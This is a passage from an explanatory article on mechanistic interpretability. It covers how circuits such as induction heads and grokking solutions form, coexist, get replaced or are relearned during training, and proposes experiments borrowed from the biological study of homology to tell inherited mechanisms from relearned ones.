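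Nanda and colleagues then used the key frequencies to define two progress measures and computed them at checkpoints throughout the run. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant remain in the network's output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should disrupt answers that the network calculates with those frequencies, but not answers it has memorised.

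| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Interventions show that the network had two solutions for addition at the same time. At the end of memorisation, it did not need the key frequencies to answer its training examples. Over the next 8,000 epochs it came to depend on them, although its training and test losses changed little. It still had the memorised solution at that point and lost it only during cleanup. Because the two solutions coexisted, the conjunction test rules out the possibility that one was a later form of the other. Someone who saw only the network's answers might instead conclude that a single mechanism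 started out narrow and became more general.

This use of the test has two weak points. The key frequencies come from the final network, so an early calculation based on other frequencies would have counted as memorisation. Nanda and colleagues also separated the two solutions by their effects on the output, without finding separate components for the memorised one. Both solutions may use the same neurons, so they are "parts" only in the sense that removing one leaves the other working.

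Later work has nonetheless relied on the idea of two coexisting solutions. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised solution acts as noise on unseen sums, and grokking occurs when the general algorithm becomes strong enough to compete with it. This would explain why accuracy jumps so long after the general algorithm has formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with the idea that the general solution prevails because weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. This account correctly predicted that some networks would generalise only in part ("semi-grokking") and that a network that had grokked could go back to memorising ("ungrokking"), a reversal that the idea of a single improving mechanism gives no reason to expect.

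The general solution also has repeated parts. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each respond mainly to a single frequency, 44 of them to frequency 14. The five frequencies do the same kind of calculation side by side, like vertebrae, and the network needs all five, since ablating any one raised the loss considerably.

### Redundant induction heads

Induction heads can be far less dependent on one another. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight heads on short sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labelled characters and then a third of the same class as one of them, and the network had to supply the third character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorise them.

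All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Head 3 formed first and was the strongest. Singh and colleagues tested the heads in two ways:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Ablate any one head other than head 3 | Almost unchanged |
| Ablate head 3 | About 98–99% |
| Ablate every head except head 3 | About 98% |
| Ablate every head except head 2 | About 75% |

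Choosing at random between the two labels shown would give 50% accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the single ablations would conclude that seven of the heads do nothing. But together those seven can do nearly as well as head 3 does alone, which is why Singh and colleagues warn against relying on single ablations. Such heads could also fail the stricter continuity requirement while working perfectly well.

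Connections do not clearly distinguish these heads either. The first layer had three previous-token heads, one of which supported three different induction heads and another of which supported two. An anatomist matching parts by their connections, as Geoffroy did, could not identify these heads by a unique partner.

The heads may have influenced each other's development. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct the errors left by earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. Head 3 made most of its copying errors on two labels, which heads 1 and 5 copied almost perfectly. But the sequences that head 3 got wrong tended to be hard for the other heads too. Head 1 formed second in the full network, yet it was among the slowest to learn when it was the only active head in its layer, so the other heads probably affected when it formed.

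Redundancy seems to depend partly on what else the network contains. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models with versions that have an added component for copying from the context. In a test with repeated sequences, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while the altered ones had four, one of which usually performed most of the induction. A group of induction heads is therefore a little like a backbone, which has different numbers of vertebrae in different species. Biologists can treat the backbone as one character and the number of vertebrae as its state.

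### An old part and a new one side by side

In Pythia 1B, one attention head took over from another as the main head in the circuit for subject-verb agreement, but both had a considerable effect at step 8,000. Because they coexisted, they are two separate parts, like the two jaw joints of *Morganucodon*.

Induction heads also replace one another. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested every head at ten checkpoints in each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. About two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit already passed the test within the first 2% of training. But many other heads that passed early no longer passed by the end, and some of the final heads joined late, so the early and final sets shared only about a third of their combined members.

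Xu then ablated groups of heads to find out what had happened to those that dropped out. Some had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, and ablating them no longer affected induction. Others had become duplicate-token heads, and induction still depended on them. A researcher using only the attention test would record both cases as replacements, but the duplicate-token heads had stayed in the circuit and only their function had changed.

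Two mechanisms can also coexist and share a component. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) changed the task with handwritten characters so that each class kept the same label throughout training. The network could then answer by copying the label next to the matching character, or by remembering the right label and finding it among the two shown.

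Both strategies give the same answer on training sequences. To distinguish them, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. After the swap, a network that copies gives the label now attached to the matching character, while one that remembers gives the label from training. The network relied mainly on copying at first, had both strategies from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and relied almost entirely on memory by the end.

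The researchers located the change by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the network's behaviour changed little, except at the very start of training. When they kept the first layer fixed from some checkpoint onwards, the behaviour stopped changing. The second-layer heads had therefore served both strategies almost unmodified, while the first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

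The two strategies are different mechanisms by the conjunction test, but that result does not apply to their components. The second-layer heads before and after the change are homologous as heads that find and copy a label, but not as halves of an induction circuit. The strategies also helped each other form. Copying could not develop quickly on its own and depended on the slow growth of the strategy that later replaced it.

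### Two parts or one distributed part

The test of conjunction assumes that researchers have already decided what counts as one part, which is hard when a function is spread over many components. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads from a language model in order of their copying scores, lowest first. The total capacity for copying declined almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute. If so, the number of "copying heads", and therefore the number of parts the test would find, depends mainly on the threshold a researcher chooses. However, a capacity for copying does not prove that the network uses it.

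*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a sign that a group of heads can behave as a unit. In its experiments on Pythia 160M, some heads became much weaker induction heads while others became stronger. In the 14M model, the changes were smaller and mostly in the same direction for all heads.

Ablating two heads separately and then together gives some idea of how they are related. In this invented example, the numbers are how far the correct answer's score falls:

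| Relation between heads A and B | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions that add up | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Each can fully replace the other | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both are necessary steps of one mechanism | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Accuracy can make two heads look interchangeable when their contributions simply add up. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5.5 points, of which one head contributes 2 and the other 3. Ablating either head leaves a positive lead, so accuracy stays the same. In the 2024 study of redundant heads, the loss kept falling as the researchers switched the heads on one after another, which suggests that their contributions added up even where accuracy hardly changed.

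These patterns do not show whether the heads are separate parts or pieces of one distributed part, because the effects of such pieces could also add up. Testing whether each head can develop without the others would help distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues trained their small network eight more times, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every head learned the task, though more slowly than the full set. This is good evidence that the heads were repeated parts rather than pieces of one part, at least in that network.

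Interventions that last throughout training can also reveal parts that checkpoints do not. Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which fixes some activations at chosen values from the first step while the rest of the network learns around them. With a single induction head and nothing clamped, the loss dropped abruptly over about 200,000 steps. When they clamped activations so that the first layer's operations were perfect from the start, the drop took about 75,000 steps. When they did the same for the whole matching operation, leaving the network only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They concluded that the single abrupt change came from three interacting parts: attending to and passing on the previous token, matching, and copying. When they instead perfected the same operations at each saved checkpoint of a normal run, all the curves were abrupt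 and the difference was not visible.

A similar experiment could settle what happens in a handover. A researcher would take a checkpoint where the old and new heads are both active, hold the old head's output at zero, and continue training. If the new head develops at its usual rate, the two are independent parts. If it develops faster, they are separate parts competing to perform the same function, and if it stalls, it depended on the old head. Clamping has so far been used mainly on small networks like this one, where training takes little enough compute to repeat many times.

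## Telling an inherited mechanism from one learned again

Suppose an attention head copies repeated text at step 2,000 and does so in much the same way at step 143,000. The head may have kept the mechanism throughout, or lost it and learned it again. The architecture, the loss and the kind of data were the same both times, so they could have produced the same mechanism twice.

Biologists call the return of a lost trait a reversal, and they count it as homoplasy, along with convergence and parallelism. Frogs lost the teeth in their lower jaw more than 200 million years ago, but one South American species, *Gastrotheca guentheri*, has them and seems to have regained them. Most frogs still have teeth in the upper jaw, so its ancestors probably never lost the ability to make teeth. A mechanism in a network could have a similar history. An induction head might stop copying while its previous-token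 head stayed in place, and a new induction head could then form that used the same previous-token head.

### Different seeds as a control

Runs with different seeds have no trained ancestor in common, so whatever their mechanisms share must have arisen without inheritance. This gives researchers a baseline. If A and B are two such runs, a simple measure of what run A's own history adds is

excess = similarity(A early, A late) − similarity(A early, B late).

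A similarity of 0.80 between the early and late heads of run A is hardly evidence of inheritance if the early head also has a similarity of 0.78 with its best match in the late checkpoint of run B, but it is much better evidence if that match has a similarity of 0.30. The baseline from run B also gives an estimate of how likely separately formed mechanisms are to match, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

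The PolyPythias runs allow a rough version of this comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds and each model's agreement with its own final checkpoint. Between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, agreement with the final checkpoint was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, the same level at which agreement between seeds settled. By this measure, a model at step 10,000 was no closer to its own final version than a finished model from an unrelated run was. Agreement with the final checkpoint rose above that level only later.

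Agreement between seeds had been higher near step 1,000, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect this peak is an artefact, because all the models may have started with the same wrong answers.

The timing of changes was also similar across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted the checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. In the 160M runs, the third change of state came at step 61,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only 1,500 steps. Trott found that the onset of attention to the previous token also varied little between seeds, although its position varied more. *In-Context Algebra* reports that transformers trained on algebra problems with changing symbols went through learning stages in the same order across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a similar overall organisation in four runs of a small model. A mechanism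 that appears at the usual time and in the usual order may therefore have developed independently of an earlier one.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions instead of their chosen answers. They used five seeds for each of the five PolyPythias sizes and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token w:

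KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)).

If both models give two words a probability of 0.5 each, the divergence is 0. If the second model instead gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, the similarity between seeds went through four phases:

| Steps | Similarity between seeds | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
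| 16–256 | Rises sharply | Probabilities follow overall word frequency |
| 256–2,000 | Falls sharply | Context begins to affect predictions |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | In-context learning improves |

The loss fell throughout, so the models were all improving even while they diverged. Larger models became similar again faster, whereas the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Models trained from different seeds were also more alike on common words and function words, such as "the", than on nouns and verbs. On rare tokens, they ended up less alike than they began.

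The baseline depends on the checkpoint and the input. Two models at step 256 give similar predictions because neither uses much context, so their similarity is not evidence of shared circuits. The baseline also depends on the measure, since van der Wal and colleagues found no late rise in agreement. A researcher should use the same measure and inputs for the control as for the comparison within a run.

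Both studies measured mainly what models predict, and different mechanisms can give the same predictions. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads directly. They trained 26 designs of small language model, most of them with 50 seeds each. For each head they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the results:

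stability of head i = average over other runs of max over heads j of s(i, j),

where s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention patterns, averaged over a set of prompts. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5.

A matching attention pattern in layer 1 would thus provide almost no evidence of inheritance, though one in layer 5 could provide some. The stability scores are probably somewhat too high. Heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours, which makes a good match easy to find. The first token can also attend only to itself, so any two heads agree there, which raises the score more in short prompts. Consistent with this, stability fell sharply as prompts grew longer. It rose substantially when Bali and colleagues trained with weight decay, so control runs need the same optimiser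 settings as the run under study.

### Parallelism and deep homology

Runs with different seeds usually share more than the pressure to predict text. For example, two Pythia runs of the same size have the same architecture and optimiser, and their training text comes from the same collection. Similarity between them is better described as parallelism than as pure convergence, because they share internal constraints as well as outside pressures. If a transformer and a network without attention heads learned to copy text in similar ways, the similarity would be closer to convergence.

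Biologists call it "deep homology" when separately evolved structures develop using the same inherited genes. Insect legs and vertebrate limbs are not homologous as limbs, but related genes help lay out both. A shared architecture is somewhat like these genes, since it makes similar mechanisms likely in every training run. However, the genes already had functions in the common ancestor, while an untrained architecture contains nothing learned.

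Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint might inherit a previous-token head, and each might then form a new circuit around it. The head would be homologous, but the circuits as wholes would not, because each formed after the models split. A researcher who found the head in both circuits might wrongly conclude that the models had inherited the whole circuit.

Researchers disagree about how similar unrelated networks should become. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, sufficiently capable systems with enough data converge on one representation of reality, whatever their architecture. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that representations match only where systems develop under overlapping constraints, such as similar data and objectives. "Umwelt" is the biological term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it.

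If the Platonic hypothesis is right, the baseline should rise as models improve, making similarity a poorer guide to inheritance in the largest ones. Bosch and colleagues' view implies that the baseline depends on how closely the control matches the original run, so a control from another model family would set it too low. Larger Pythia models reconverged faster, which fits the Platonic hypothesis but does not rule out the other view, because those models shared nearly all their constraints. On either view, networks can become similar without inheriting anything from one another.

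Even a network trained from a new seed is not a strict enough control for relearning. When a network loses a mechanism and learns it again, the second version forms among the same surrounding components as the first, in a slot that began training with the same weights, whereas a network trained from another seed shares neither. Similarity above the seed baseline could therefore come from these shared conditions even if the mechanism lapsed.

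### Congruence with a recorded family tree

Patterson's test of congruence checks a proposed homology against a family tree. Biologists usually have to infer the tree, which can lead to the circularity Roffé describes. Developers can record which checkpoint each model came from.

Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint to make models A and B, trains them for a while, and copies each again to make A1, A2, B1 and B2. At the end, only A1 and B1 have a certain mechanism. Someone who inferred the tree from this mechanism alone would group A1 with B1 and assume a single origin. The recorded tree rules that grouping out, but it still allows two histories with the same number of changes:

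- The original checkpoint lacked the mechanism, and A1 and B1 each gained it.
- The original checkpoint had the mechanism, and A2 and B2 each lost it.

Counting the changes each explanation requires cannot show whether a mechanism was inherited or learned again. A biologist would need more species or a lucky fossil to find out, but a researcher can load the original checkpoint and test it for the mechanism, which makes saved checkpoints even more useful than the tree.

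The record does not determine what counts as the same mechanism. Agnarsson and Coddington (2008), in *Quantitative tests of primary homology*, argue that congruence tests only the states of a character, and that only a closer study of similarity can test the character itself. If two models have an induction head in different slots, the tree can show whether "has an induction head" changed once or twice, but not whether the two heads should count as one character.

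*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that combine the weights of several trained models into one. A merged model has several parents, like a hybrid plant, so it does not fit on a tree of descent. A mechanism in it may come from any of its parents.

The checkpoints of an ordinary training run form a single line without branches, so the congruence test cannot be applied to them. Researchers have to create branches or intervene in the run some other way.

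### Three experiments and their possible results

The table lists three experiments for deciding whether a late mechanism descends from an early one. "Details" here means features that the task doesn't determine, such as which tokens a head copies badly. Researchers have tried parts of all three experiments, but mostly to answer other questions.

| Experiment | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
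| Branch the run both before and after the mechanism formed | Only the later branches agree on its slot and details | They inherited it |
| | Neither group agrees | Training replaced the early mechanism |
| | Both groups agree | Something earlier fixed the details, so agreement is weak evidence |
| Erase the mechanism and continue training | It returns in another slot or with other details | A close match in the undisturbed run is evidence of inheritance |
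| | It does not return | The undisturbed run probably kept it |
| | It returns unchanged | A close match is weak evidence |
| Transplant a component between checkpoints | It works, but one from another seed does not | Its connections to the rest of the network persisted |
| | It fails | The component or its surroundings changed |

### Branching a run

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the basic branching method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained an image-recognition network to step k, made two copies, and trained each to the end with the data in a different order. The two finished networks counted as linearly mode connected if mixing their weights produced almost no barrier, which they measured in error instead of loss.

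All but the smallest of their networks failed this test when the copies separated at the start. Halfway between the two, the error rose to the level of random guessing. The copies became connected if they separated after the following points:

| Network | Point of separation | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Epoch 28 | 16% |
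| ResNet-50 | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which might explain the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and trained every copy for a full course after the split. The results did not change.

This suggests that a network settles early into one region of weight space, and that its descendants stay close enough for their parts to line up. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports, as a control, that branches from different early runs were not connected, even if they split at the same epoch and then received the data in the same order. The main directions in their weight matrices also did not agree. The same later data therefore could not replace shared early training.

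Later work makes the date of commitment less definite. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the branching experiment and measured how sharply the loss curves around the line between two copies. Differences in curvature remained even when the copies had split too late for a loss barrier to appear between them. Two copies might therefore pass the usual test while training still tends to keep them apart.

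Early training is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, but slightly changed the weights of one. Early in training, changing a single weight made the copies diverge, while later it took a larger change. A researcher who reran Pythia's early steps to fill a gap between checkpoints could therefore get a different training history if the hardware introduced tiny rounding differences.

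This sensitivity partly helps in testing for homology. If copies with the same starting weights often end up with different details, agreement in those details is less likely to come from the starting weights alone. But these experiments compared whole networks. Two networks could be connected even if one had lost a small circuit and relearned it elsewhere, because the effect on overall error might be tiny. To test whether an induction head is inherited, a researcher would have to branch a language model at, say, steps 500 and 5,000 and look for the head in every branch.

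Connectivity can also mislead about ancestry, because it appears either when networks share early training or when researchers reorder the neurons of unrelated networks to align them (*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026). According to *BUMP* (2026), Theus and co-workers were the first to align transformers successfully in this way, in 2025. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies alignment methods to independently trained language models. Connectivity can therefore count as a sign of descent only when it appears without any realignment.

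### Fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuned versions of one model are the most common branches in practice. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that they are connected much more strongly than independently trained models, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no barrier between language models given two quite different kinds of further training, evolution strategies and a form of reinforcement learning. Still, a barrier does not rule out a common ancestor. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned copies of a language model ended up in separate regions, and they found that more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

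A few studies have followed a circuit through fine-tuning. Prakash and co-workers (2024) found that fine-tuning on code, mathematics and instructions strengthened a model's existing mechanism for entity tracking, the ability to follow things described in a text. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, extended this work to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that has not been repeated ("Mary" rather than "John").

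They fine-tuned the model on the task itself for up to 100 epochs and worked out its circuit at several points. After 3 epochs, the circuit gave the correct name an average lead of 11.50 over the repeated one. The heads of the original circuit, run alone in the fine-tuned model, gave a lead of about 9.3, or 81% of the total. After 100 epochs, their share was 98%. New heads also joined the circuit. For example, head 10 of layer 10, which had been a backup that copied the correct name mainly when other heads failed, became a regular name mover.

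The original heads together still contributed most of the circuit's effect, at the same places in the network and with the same roles. Inheritance is far more plausible here than relearning, because performance on the task improved throughout and there is no evident reason why training would have removed the circuit. But the checkpoints are whole epochs apart, and a large combined contribution does not prove that every head contributed continuously.

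### Erasing a mechanism and training on

Chhabra and colleagues also damaged the circuit and then repaired it. In one version, they fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended with a random name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". After 3 epochs, the name-mover heads no longer copied the correct name. When they then fine-tuned the damaged model on correct sentences, the old circuit returned, and head 9 of layer 9 was again a name mover, stronger than before.

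The return to the same head suggests that something survived, and the damage after 3 epochs was indeed incomplete. Given a sentence about John and Mary, the model still ranked "Mary" first, with a score of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth", making "Mary" about 1.35 times as likely as "Elizabeth". The retraining may have amplified what was left of the circuit.

In another version, the training sentences ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Within 5 epochs, the average lead of the correct name fell from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong one. The parts of the circuit changed in different ways:

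- The name movers still copied a name, but now the repeated one.
- The heads that had worked against the correct name now worked against the repeated one.
- The S-inhibition heads, which normally turn the name movers away from the repeated name, no longer had a significant effect under ablation.

The circuit recovered after retraining in this case too. The name movers could count as homologous throughout, as heads that copy a name, even though their state changed in between. The case for the S-inhibition heads is weaker because their effect stopped for a time. They would count as inherited only if something directly underlying that effect had persisted, such as their connections to the name movers.

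Chhabra and colleagues describe the recovery as the model relearning its original mechanisms, and they report a similar result for a second task. Returning to the same heads does not prove that the network retained anything from its first training, however, as a network with just two weights can show. Let its output be u × v × x, where x is the input, and suppose task A requires uv = 2 and task B requires uv = 0. Under gradient descent with very small steps, u² − v² never changes:

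| Stage | u | v | uv | u² − v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After task B | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After task A again | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on B removes the behaviour completely and reduces v to zero, yet both weights return exactly to their old values when training on A resumes. A network that started with u = 1.73 and v = 0 and had never been trained on A would reach the same values. The recovery therefore depends on the task and on a quantity fixed by the starting weights, not on whether the network had learned A before.

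*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) reports a similar result in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The networks were trained on task A, then task B, then task A again. In the linear networks, even properties of the weights that didn't affect the output depended on the task and the starting weights, not on the training history. Large transformers may not behave this way, but the result shows why a removal experiment needs a control.

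The ideal control would be a network of the same age, with a similar surrounding network, that had never learned the mechanism. It could be made by branching the training run before the mechanism formed and preventing it from forming, for example by holding the relevant head's output at zero. If the erased mechanism returned faster than the control learned it, something useful had probably survived the erasure. If both took equally long and the mechanism ended up in the same slot, the surrounding network would be enough to explain the return.

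Fine-tuning on bad data to erase a mechanism can leave traces of it throughout the network, whereas reinitialising a head removes everything stored in that head. In the experiment described earlier, new induction heads formed after researchers reinitialised the emerging ones. Any induction head in a reset position had to be new, so such heads could serve as known examples of relearning to compare with suspected cases.

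### Moving components between checkpoints

A component can work in another network only if that network supplies the inputs it needs and can use its output. Separately trained networks usually represent the same information in different directions, so an attention head moved between them should fail unless researchers first align the networks. If a head works when moved between two distant checkpoints of one run, that is evidence that its connections to the rest of the network have lasted.

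Two partial examples are Dahiya and Blondin's transplant of a mature suppressor head into an early Pythia checkpoint and the layer swaps in the work on handwritten characters. The transplant showed that the rest of the early model could already work with the head. Because it overwrote whatever was in the early slot, it did not show whether the mechanism was already there.

A transplant can also succeed when a mechanism was lost and relearned. If an induction head disappears while its previous-token head remains, a new induction head would have to read from the same direction as the old one, because the previous-token head still writes there. The old head might then work well when transplanted into the later network, even though the later head did not descend from it. Its success would show only that the connections persisted.

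Cross-model activation patching, which Chhabra and colleagues adopted from Prakash and colleagues, transfers activations between models instead of weights. The researcher gives two models the same input and replaces a component's activation in one with the corresponding activation from the other. When Chhabra and colleagues moved attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original, the heads of the original circuit performed better.

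Attention patterns are weaker evidence of descent than weights or head outputs, because they only specify which tokens a head attends to. They do not depend on the arbitrary directions in which a network stores information, so Bali and colleagues could compare them across seeds. But a pattern from an unrelated run might work just as well as an inherited one. A researcher could better test for inheritance by moving the head's output, then repeating the test with the best-matching head from another seed.

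### Looking for a mechanism that returns by itself

There seems to be no documented case of a mechanism that disappeared during ordinary training and later returned in the same components. The nearest candidates are the two outlier runs of Pythia 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues identified five states from the weights, and the stable runs passed through them in order. The outlier runs sometimes returned to an earlier state, and their performance dropped sharply at the same time.

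These statistics can return without an earlier mechanism returning. One of the same two runs lost subject-verb agreement and relearned it with almost entirely different neurons, which is the clearest known example of relearning within a run.

The lack of other cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Researchers have usually traced mechanisms backwards from the final model or chosen the best head afresh at each checkpoint, and the public checkpoints would miss many short lapses. The fifty PolyPythias runs would be a good place to search, since a program could test every head at every checkpoint and list those that pass, fail and pass again. A researcher could then branch one of these runs both during the gap and before the mechanism first formed. If the mechanism returned to the same head in every branch from the gap, but formed in various heads in the earlier branches, something must have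 survived the gap.
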